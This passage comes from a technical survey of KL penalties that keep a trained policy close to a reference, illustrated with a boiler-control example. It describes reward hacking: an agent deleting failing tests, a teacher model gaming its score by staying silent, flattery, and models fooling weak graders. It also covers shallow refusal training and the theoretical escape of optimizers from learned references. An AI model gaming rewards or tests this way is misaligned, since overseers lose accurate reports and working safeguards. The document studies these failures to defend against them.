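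They also propose training against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation r. The resulting objective again rewards the proxy and penalizes chi-squared divergence in occupancy, but with different weights. In their tests, it achieved true rewards similar to the original method's and better worst-case results, but designers still have to choose r.

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't help if the best behavior visits unfamiliar states. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) point out that defenses which keep a policy near a safe reference must trade off suppressing exploits against allowing real improvement. If the intended behavior is at least as far from the reference as the exploit and earns a lower proxy reward, no penalty weight can make it score higher than the exploit. Their alternative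 uses no reference. Before learning from a surprising new experience, the program predicts how it would behave if it learned from the experience and how it would behave if it didn't. It discards the experience if the behavior without it scores higher under the program's current estimate of reward. This method matched training on the true reward in seven simulated tasks, but it needs a starting set of experiences free of exploits.

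Durkin and colleagues' HOFLON controller avoids the discriminator by penalizing combinations of state and action that look unlike those in the plant's records. But it takes the current state as given when it chooses an action, so its penalty doesn't account for unfamiliar states that the action may lead to later.

### Why the two penalties coincide for a single reply

In ordinary RLHF, the model writes a single reply and does not affect which prompts it receives, so the two policies can differ only in their replies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action and occupancy divergences are identical in this setting. They also prove that the two KL divergences are identical when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

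Their language-model experiment could therefore compare only KL with chi-squared. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a small one served as the proxy. The reference scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced that to 9.16. The two penalties gave scores much closer to each other, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared, and the chi-squared scores varied less between runs.

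### Agents that act over many steps

An agent that edits files, runs commands and reads the results influences what it sees next. Whether action and occupancy penalties differ for such an agent depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including every tool result, the total KL divergence in the agent's tokens still equals the divergence between transcripts, because each tool result has the same probability under both policies given the transcript so far, and these probabilities cancel out. But the people responsible for a code repository care about the files, and many transcripts lead to the same files.

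*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives a formula that separates changes in action from changes in outcome. The KL divergence between two models' outputs at one step equals the divergence between the next states they lead to, plus the average divergence among outputs that lead to the same state. Suppose the reference deletes a failing test once in 1,000 tasks and the trained agent does so once in 10. This change contributes only 0.37 nats, while a slightly different style in a 500-word summary, at 0.02 nats a word, contributes 10. A penalty on tokens would therefore discourage the new style far more than the deletion.

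The changes allowed in valve settings each minute add up over a day. Similarly, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the changes allowed at each token add up over a turn. According to *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early changes also matter more because they affect everything that follows, so a single cap for all positions gives only a loose guarantee. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* found that the error allowed by classical bounds grows with the square of the sequence length, and derived bounds that grow more slowly. All three papers deal with drift from the model that generated the training samples, but divergence from a fixed reference accumulates in the same way.

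If an agent makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 and never recovers, it will spend an average of about 5 steps of a 100-step task off course, and about 19 steps of a 200-step task. Tests on agents show that errors lead them into unfamiliar states. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix software bugs by imitating a larger one. They measured the KL divergence between each small model and the larger one in situations the small model had reached by itself. With ordinary imitation of the larger model's transcripts, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 nats per token, then rose to 0.126 with further training. A developer who measured it only on the larger model's transcripts could have missed the rise.

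Li and colleagues then let the two models take turns during a task and trained the small one on what the larger one would have done at each point. The divergence stayed near 0.10, and the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 27.3% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 22.9% after ordinary imitation. This training is similar to the operators' corrections in the tank, because the small model learns how the larger one recovers from mistakes the larger one wouldn't have made itself.

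Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report a more reassuring result in *Drift No More?*. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, turn by turn, in simulated conversations about shopping and flights and in a rewriting task with conflicting instructions. The KL divergence settled at a roughly constant level instead of growing. Reminders of the goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smallest Llama model. The researchers infer a restoring force because high values tended to fall at the next turn, but random variation around a fixed level would produce the same pattern.

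Their measure also can't show whether the conversations drifted over time. At each turn, both models saw the conversation that the tested model had produced, so the divergence only compares how they would respond next to the same conversation. The controller in the uncorrected tank has a constant divergence by this measure, even though the level rises all day.

Penalties on tokens can also block changes that an agent needs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that one training recipe kept models reasoning by themselves instead of making full use of their tools. It attributes this to a strong KL penalty combined with a tight limit on each update, but doesn't separate their effects. Such a penalty also doesn't directly constrain the text that tools send back. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, trace training collapses to this text, which leads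 models to write very unlikely tokens. The problem grows over successive turns. To prevent it, they discarded any attempt containing a turn with neither code nor a final answer.

No published experiment appears to have compared action and occupancy penalties on a language model that uses tools. One difficulty is choosing the discriminator's input. A discriminator given whole transcripts may learn to recognize the trained model by its style, while one given only a list of the files the agent changed will miss an email the agent sent.

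## When the reference is learned and the situation is new

The reference policy is a model of what operators did, learned from their records. When the controller drifts into states that operators rarely visited, there are few records to learn from and the model's output is a guess, so engineers also lose a reliable standard for judging the controller. The penalty still keeps the controller close to that guess, even if the operators would have acted differently.

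### What the records leave out

Plant records mix different ways of operating. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that many processes run in several modes, with different recipes, set points or equipment sizes, and that each mode produces a different pattern in the data. Operators also differ, even on simple tasks. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience trained a robot arm to hang mugs by taking over when necessary. One operator's interventions made up 34.6% of the first round, and the other two operators' about 16%.

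A single bell curve fitted to such a mixture has the wrong width as well as the wrong center. For the two shifts that run a valve at 45% and 55%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of 5.4 points because it counts the gap between the shifts as ordinary variation. The disagreement between operators therefore weakens the penalty and lets the controller move the valve further. With a reward of 0.5 per point and β at 1, the best penalized controller opens the valve to 64.5% on average, compared with about 57% under a reference that kept the two shifts apart.

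Operators respond to some things that the plant's data historian doesn't record. Zhan and colleagues note that parts of a boiler are so hot and highly pressurized that sensors can't fully capture their state. Suppose an operator hears a coal mill rumble and cuts its feed. The records show the cut but not the rumble, so a clone reproduces the cut as a rare random action. If operators do this 1% of the time, a controller that never does it has a KL divergence from the clone of about 0.01 nats.

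Start-ups and upsets are scarce in the records. If a boiler starts up four times a year, takes 12 hours each time, and is logged every 30 seconds, only 5,760 of the year's 1.05 million or so readings, about half a percent, come from start-ups. A clone trained to minimize its average error therefore gains little from fitting them well. The readings also cover only four examples of how to start the boiler, possibly by four different crews.

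Even a perfect clone of the operators' behavior reproduces any poor practice in it, such as running a boiler with too much air. Zhan and colleagues criticize earlier offline methods for staying so close to the data that they had little chance of improving on mediocre operators.

### A clone that is too certain

A clone often gives a spread of actions as well as an average, and the KL penalty depends heavily on that spread. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the spread tends to shrink in states unlike those demonstrated, where it should grow. They trained neural networks on demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand, and each network produced a bell curve of actions for every state. The curve was narrow but had a sensible width near the demonstrations, and its width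 collapsed almost to zero away from them. Training only rewards the network for fitting the demonstrated states, so nothing in the data keeps the curve wide elsewhere.

The collapse makes the penalty extremely strict in the states where the clone's average is least reliable. Suppose a valve clone's standard deviation σ falls from 2 points to 0.1 in an unfamiliar state. A controller that sets the valve 2 points away from the clone's average then incurs a penalty of 200 nats instead of 0.5, even if its standard deviation shrinks to match the clone's. The penalty's gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ² and can outweigh the reward during training.

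To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues changed only the variance of a reference policy whose average actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 in simulated walking and running tasks, the divergence and the gradients grew extremely large, and the agents learned poorly or not at all. At still smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

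The obvious repairs didn't work. Rewarding the clone for a wider spread produced patches of high variance in odd places, but the spread was still larger near the demonstrations than away from them. Combining several networks didn't fully prevent the collapse. Setting a minimum variance keeps the divergence finite, but the penalty needs to weaken as the clone's average becomes less reliable, and a constant minimum can't make it do that. The clone that Swazinna and colleagues use in LION outputs a single action with no spread, so it can't collapse this way. But LION's penalty on squared distance is equally strict in states that operators never visited and states they visited every day.

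Rudner and colleagues' remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new state from similar recorded states and gives a wider spread the less similar they are. With 25 demonstrations of the door task, an agent trained with this reference succeeded 90% of the time after 100,000 steps in the simulator, while the best earlier method needed four times as many steps. Another test used references that had the same average action and differed only in their spread. Agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse with the spreads from neural networks, but succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the spread from the Gaussian process.

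The time needed to evaluate this reference grows with the square of the number of recorded points. Rudner and colleagues used up to 15,000 points. A year of boiler readings would take about 4,900 times as long as 15,000 points, unless engineers thinned the data.

The remedy also has a more basic problem in a plant. A realistically wide spread weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states, so it permits bad actions as well as the good ones that an overconfident clone would block. That suits agents that can explore in a simulator and learn from failure. Suppose, however, that a boiler receives a new kind of coal and the reference's standard deviation rises to 10 points. A controller can then move a damper by 10 points with a penalty of half a nat, and offline training provides no correction if the move is a mistake.

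### Closeness to a model of trusted people

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues examine what a strong optimizer can do with that freedom. They distinguish the trusted policy, which is what certain people would actually do, from the model of it that serves as the reference. The people don't have to perform well, as long as they avoid the particular bad outcomes the designers fear.

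Designers want KL(policy‖trusted) to be small. Fitting the model to records makes KL(trusted‖model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖model) small, but KL(policy‖trusted) can still be large. Suppose operators never close a certain damper completely, but the model assigns this action a probability of 0.1%. KL(trusted‖model) is then only 0.001 nats. A controller that copies the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the operators. If KL(policy‖model) is limited to 1 nat per decision, a controller can close the damper completely 22% of the time.

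Engineers can't simply penalize KL(policy‖trusted) instead. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) explains that calculating it requires access to the expert's policy, while recorded demonstrations are enough for KL(trusted‖policy).

More data reduces the excess probability, but the protection grows slowly. Laplace's rule gives an event that has not happened in n decisions a probability of 1/(n + 2) at the next one. If a damper has not been closed in a million decisions, a controller needs 13.8 nats to make closing it certain. After a hundred million, it needs 18.4. A hundred times as much data therefore adds 4.6 nats of protection in a familiar situation, and may add none in a new one.

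### Four steps and a theorem

Cohen and colleagues assume that the reference is a Bayesian model of the trusted people. Such a model contains many hypotheses about how they act. It weights each hypothesis by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted their actions so far, and then averages the predictions. The argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, the model must give some probability to actions that the people would never take, because the records don't rule them out.
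2. An optimizer can find such actions and make them much likelier.
3. Behavior that earns nearly the highest possible reward has a short description, such as "do whatever maximizes this score".
4. A model that favors simple hypotheses is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

Suppose a plant has burned one kind of coal for ten years and then receives another. One hypothesis in the learned reference is that operators will treat the new coal cautiously. Another is that they will do whatever raises measured efficiency, and it has a thousandth of the total weight. Both predict the same actions with the old coal, so ten years of records leave their relative weights unchanged. When the new coal arrives, a controller can maximize measured efficiency for an hour or a year, and its total divergence from the reference will be at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, in either case.

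The total stays this low because the model updates the weights on its hypotheses using the whole history, including the controller's own actions. After enough efficiency-maximizing moves, most of the weight is on the hypothesis that operators maximize efficiency, and further moves of the same kind add almost no divergence. If the reference were a clone that took only the current sensor readings as input, each new move would add to the total. A language model is more prone to this problem than such a clone because its input includes everything it has written so far.

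Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program n bits long has an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Any program that describes the trusted people can be extended with an instruction to stop imitating them once a certain event has happened and search for actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so data from before the event doesn't change this ratio.

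Every program in the model has such a modified twin. When the event first happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and from then on they all predict the same near-optimal policy. The model therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. An optimizer can follow that policy from then on with a total divergence from the model of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

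If Δ is 100, the total is 69 nats. If engineers gave a controller a divergence budget that grew by 0.01 nats a minute, the controller could accumulate that much in less than five days by imitating the operators and waiting.

Δ includes a small constant plus the lengths of the shortest descriptions of three things: the event, the reward, and a number that combines the target level of reward with the probability the model gives to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that the third length is harder to understand. They argue that regularities in the model's predictions could reduce it, but they don't estimate it for any real system.

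More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Even a plant reaching its ten-millionth minute is a new event, and it takes few bits to describe.

The theorem proves that a near-optimal policy exists at a small divergence from the reference policy, but not that training will produce it or that it will do harm. Cohen and colleagues base the claim of harm on earlier work suggesting that nearly maximal reward often comes with bad outcomes when the reward leaves out part of what people want.

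### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in practice using the base version of Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation and served as the reference policy for a teacher. A small network that used Mixtral's internal activations learned to write the teacher's lines. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

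The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty on each token. It was too weak to restrain the teacher once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, and a penalty strong enough to do so prevented any learning from the start. They therefore built a hard divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode into the policy, and raised it gradually from zero during training.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. Silence leaves room for many more exchanges, and thirty empty replies earn 15 points, while ten delighted ones earn at most 10. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently and kept the double spacing, but it used almost all of its budget on becoming silent.

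Much of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral itself gave another empty line a high probability, so the teacher could stay silent with little further divergence. The controller in the coal example benefits in the same way from a reference that adapts to its actions.

Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts:

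| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Original Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

The teachers with larger budgets were simpler and worse. An observer could easily learn to predict the silent teacher, but a student would learn nothing from it.

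Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without changing the budget, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Much of the teacher's divergence occurs at the start, and a longer conversation mainly extends the run of empty replies that follows. They therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over an episode instead of the divergence per token.

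The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of a learned reference from the weakness a KL limit has with any reference. A limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something the reference would do only once in 22,026 times. Cohen and colleagues argue that the learned reference made this weakness worse. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the silent teacher is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text.

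Researchers cannot measure an optimizer's divergence from human writing, because nobody knows the probabilities behind that writing. They could avoid the problem by using another language model as the trusted policy. They would fit a reference to samples of its text, train an optimizer with a penalty for departing from that reference, and calculate the optimizer's divergence from both the reference and the trusted model.

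### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The excess probability in the coal example comes from averaging over hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues propose taking a minimum instead, using an imitator described by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. For each action, this imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person it is imitating to choose. Suppose three hypotheses about the operators are plausible, with equal weights, when the new coal arrives:

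| | Hold the damper | Open it slightly | Close it | Ask an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators are very cautious | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Operators are fairly cautious | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | |
| Operators maximize measured efficiency | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

The averaging model closes the damper 17% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never closes it on its own, but it queries the operators half the time. If their answers rule out the efficiency hypothesis, the minimum probabilities rise to 0.60 and 0.30, so it queries them only 10% of the time.

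As long as the plausible hypotheses include the true one, the minimum probability they assign to an action can't exceed the operators' probability of taking it. The optimizer's divergence from this reference is then at least as large as its divergence from the operators, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The reference gives zero probability to any action the operators never take, so no finite budget allows that action. The optimizer must also be able to stop and ask for help, because it may not be able to act every time and stay within the budget.

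A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses that are at least as likely. The chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million, setting α to one in a billion limits this chance to 0.1%. But designers don't know w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for estimating it, and they accept that in many settings no hypothesis will describe the person exactly.

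They prove that requests for help eventually become rare, because the cube of the probability of asking has a finite sum over all time. With the numbers above and three possible actions, the bound on that sum is about 7 × 10³⁴, which is useless for any real plant. The results were much better in their toy simulation, where an imitator with about half a million hypotheses helped a travel agent recommend restaurants to three clients. The clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

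Nobody has a practical version for large models yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be progress towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Rudner and colleagues' results support their caution, since ensembles of clones still underestimated uncertainty away from the data. If all the models assign the same high probability to an action, the minimum is just as high, and the system won't ask for help.

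A related method already works with existing models, at least on a small scale. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine several models when designers don't know which of them are safe. The algorithm draws a candidate output from one model at random and computes the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models that designers assume to be safe. If it rejects the candidate, it draws another, and it abstains after a set number of rejections. With s = 2, if two safe models each give a candidate a probability of 0.0001 and an unsafe one gives it 0.9, the algorithm accepts that candidate only about 0.03% of the time.

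This caps the likelihood ratio, so any set of harmful outputs is at most R times as likely under the algorithm as it is, on average, under the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but the algorithm never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when R was 1 and on none when R was 4.

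The method needs safe models that often assign similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may have very little overlap, especially on long texts. Overlap is more likely in short, constrained answers, so the method may suit a choice among a few damper settings better than an essay. But clones fitted to the same historian data share its gaps, so their agreement about a new kind of coal is weak evidence of what operators would do with it.

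### Asking operators in unfamiliar conditions

Other researchers have looked for simpler ways to decide when to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that Bayesian inference becomes intractable in complex environments. It instead assumes that if a mentor calls an action safe in one situation, the action is probably safe in similar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system built on this idea can perform nearly as well as its mentor in the long run while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

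The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of measurements grows. With ten measurements, the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/22) over T steps, so a year of decisions at one-minute intervals would reduce it by less than half.

These methods also assume that someone can give a good answer whenever the system asks for help. A plant controller would ask in the least familiar conditions, such as when a new coal arrives or a pump fails. The request would go to the operator Bainbridge described, who is out of practice and has little sense of what the process is doing. The guarantees cover only how the system performs relative to its mentor, so they don't protect the plant from a poor answer.

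If requests become rarer over time, as the theorems predict, operators also have less recent practice when one arrives. Engineers could have the controller hand over to them regularly during normal operation, but these methods aim to minimize requests. The theory treats the mentor as a single policy, but in a plant the operators' response depends on which shift is on duty.

### How far the argument applies

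Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They use it to model extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its failure is a warning about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. But Rudner and colleagues' clones failed in the opposite way, by giving unfamiliar actions too little probability. For a small network trained on a few demonstrations, overconfidence is probably the more common problem. Language models are closer to the theorem's assumptions, since they give almost every possible next word some probability and adapt to the text so far.

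The supposed link between high reward and simplicity remains untested. The silent teacher's behavior was simple and probably earned close to the highest possible reward, but Cohen and colleagues point out that being optimal wasn't what made it simple. In Solomonoff induction, "maximize this reward" is a short program no matter how long the search takes to run. A real network would have to do something like that search before it could give the best actions any extra probability. A network that can't do this may give the best joint setting of 30 dampers no more probability than any other setting.

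The experiment was also small, with one reference model, one reward and one opening transcript. The researchers trained seven policies and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it earned much less reward than the others. This is reasonable in a study of strong optimization, but the results therefore cover only the runs where optimization succeeded.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum, objected to the remedy proposed by Cohen and colleagues. One argued that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it depends on steps they would never have taken. A reference that rules out those steps also prevents the cure. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

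Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images altered very slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested that a penalty should check whether a summary of the behavior looks normal, as well as each token. After a few empty lines, another one looks normal to Mixtral, but the summary "the teacher never answers" probably would not.

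## Whether the penalty holds as optimizers get stronger

Developers keep improving their optimizers, so a penalty that works today may protect less in a few years. A stronger optimizer could find more exploits within the same divergence from the reference policy. Staying close to that policy could also sacrifice more performance as optimizers improve, which would give developers a reason to weaken the penalty. And the most valuable behavior may be so far from anything people do that no safe limit on divergence allows it.

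### More exploits within the same budget

Gao and colleagues tested this by training policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. The larger policy didn't over-optimize faster. The gold score, which stood in for the true reward, peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly equal. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from training.

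A larger model isn't necessarily a stronger optimizer, though. The relevant measure here is how much reward a training method gets for each nat of divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the most that any method can get in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proving that the best policy under a KL penalty gains exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the poem example with β at 1, these divergences are 0.75 and 0.38 nats, so the average reward rises by 1.13, from 1.33 to 2.46.

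They compared real methods with this limit on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit at every divergence. The widely used training methods PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it, even after an extensive search for good settings. A better training method could therefore get more reward at the same divergence, whether or not the reward is right.

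Suppose a training method has a budget of 0.75 nats in the poem example and uses 0.5 of them on changes in style that don't affect the score. The remaining 0.25 nats can raise flattery from 1% of replies to about 12%. A method that used the whole budget on flattery would raise it to 27%. A developer who tested the budget with the first method would underestimate how much flattery the budget allows.

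Later comparisons of model size kept the training settings the same but did not hold divergence from the reference policy constant, and their results differ. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical prompts while a weak model graded their answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger models checked the grades. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the stronger models rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold. In its test environment, visible cheating appeared only in models that also showed a measurable grasp of what the evaluator would accept. Both results could hold if even a 7-billion-parameter model is capable enough to fool a weak grader.

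The kind of exploit may also change with capability. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets rely more on simple features such as answer length. People easily notice padding, so the exploits of more capable models may be harder to catch even if they are no more frequent.

### The growing cost of staying close

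Suppose the reward is accurate and normally distributed under the reference policy. An optimizer that does as well as picking the best of 100 samples gains 2.5 standard deviations of reward at a divergence of 3.6 nats, so a limit of 10 nats does not reduce its gain. An optimizer that does as well as picking the best of a trillion samples could gain about 7.1 standard deviations without the limit, but no policy within 10 nats can gain more than 4.5. The limit therefore prevents at least 2.6 standard deviations of real improvement.

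*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a dilemma in which staying close to a weak reference limits performance, but lowering β lets the policy exploit the reward's errors again. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the effect of an error grows exponentially as β falls. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, that answer's odds are about 7 times too high at β = 1 and nearly 3,000 times too high at β = 0.25.

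The amount of human feedback limits how far it is worth loosening the penalty. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that designers learn about them only from M comparisons between pairs of answers. No policy can then raise the average true reward by more than

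σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), a larger budget doesn't raise this ceiling, however good the optimizer is. With 300,000 comparisons, the most that Aouad and colleagues used, and p at one in 1,000, that happens at 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would move it only to 8.7 nats. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and a curve of this form accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in true scores.

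Many developers have dropped the penalty, as an earlier section described. This fits the prediction that the penalty's drawbacks grow with capability, but it is weak evidence because those developers were also switching to verifiable rewards, which make a penalty less necessary.

Divergence from the reference policy needn't grow if that policy improves along with the optimizer. If a better starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a million, training it to succeed every time requires a divergence of 6.9 nats instead of 13.8. But a more capable starting model may also be more likely to find a way to cheat, and cheating would then require less divergence too.

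### Behavior better than any human's

The KL divergence needed to make a behavior certain depends only on how rare that behavior is under the reference policy. A KL budget large enough to make a useful behavior certain can therefore prevent a harmful one from becoming certain only if the harmful one is rarer under the reference policy.

This condition will often fail for behavior better than any human's. Suppose the best setting for a boiler moves each of 30 dampers two standard deviations from its usual position, in a combination nobody has tried. If operators set the dampers independently, each move adds 2 nats of divergence, for a total of 60. Completely closing one damper, which operators do once in a million decisions, adds only 13.8 nats. Engineers could limit each damper to 2 nats, but the controller could still close that damper completely in 18% of decisions.

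Aouad and colleagues' bound supports the same conclusion. A gain of ten standard deviations requires at least 50 nats of divergence from the reference policy and, on their assumptions, more than 10²¹ comparisons. In practice, a reward model can learn something about one answer from comparisons of others, so it might need far fewer.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies rewards that depend only on outcomes. Such rewards are attractive because designers can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The paper focuses on cases where almost all possible outcomes are worth far less than the present state of the world. In these cases, an agent that acts at random is harmless because it achieves nothing, but an agent that skillfully pursues an arbitrary goal causes a catastrophe.

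They prove that the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward for a fully capable agent to stay above a safety threshold. Suppose true reward runs up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an agent pursuing an unrelated goal earns about one millionth. The minimum is then about 9 bits divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it chose. If that chance is at most one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 9 billion bits, while a human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, or that outcomes fall into known groups, with identical values within each group and independent values between groups. Human preferences have more structure than this, so the real requirement may be much smaller.

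Marklund and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can help an agent that has only a little information about the true reward. For some proxy and some penalty strength, the agent does better than the harmless policy it stays close to. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding that strength. They acknowledge that constraining an agent limits how much value it can produce.

### A safeguard during fine-tuning

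Some AI companies let customers fine-tune models on their own examples. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty toward the original, safe model prevents this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of subtly harmful examples, and another model judged its answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged misaligned:

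| Training examples | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training subject, no penalty | Training subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90% in every case. It also made the model learn less from the examples, which taught bad advice here but could equally teach a customer's legitimate task.

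The effect on harmless tasks varied. One task was to simplify algebra after the researchers had swapped the meanings of the plus, minus, times and division signs. The model got 30 to 38% of these problems right without the penalty, but at most 1% with it, which was no better than before training. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with 70,000 speakers, the model did slightly better with the penalty (44.6% correct) than without it (41.6%). In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. Most of these figures come from single runs.

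Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing in safe examples, equal to 5% of the training data. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, and the model could still learn the swapped signs. They also cite a finding that misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty, so a company would have to apply the penalty throughout training.

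### When safety depends on a few words

A small divergence can separate a model that refuses harmful requests from one that complies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training on harmful answers, and found that the KL divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. After safety training, a Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Much of the benefit of safety training can therefore come from changing how replies begin.

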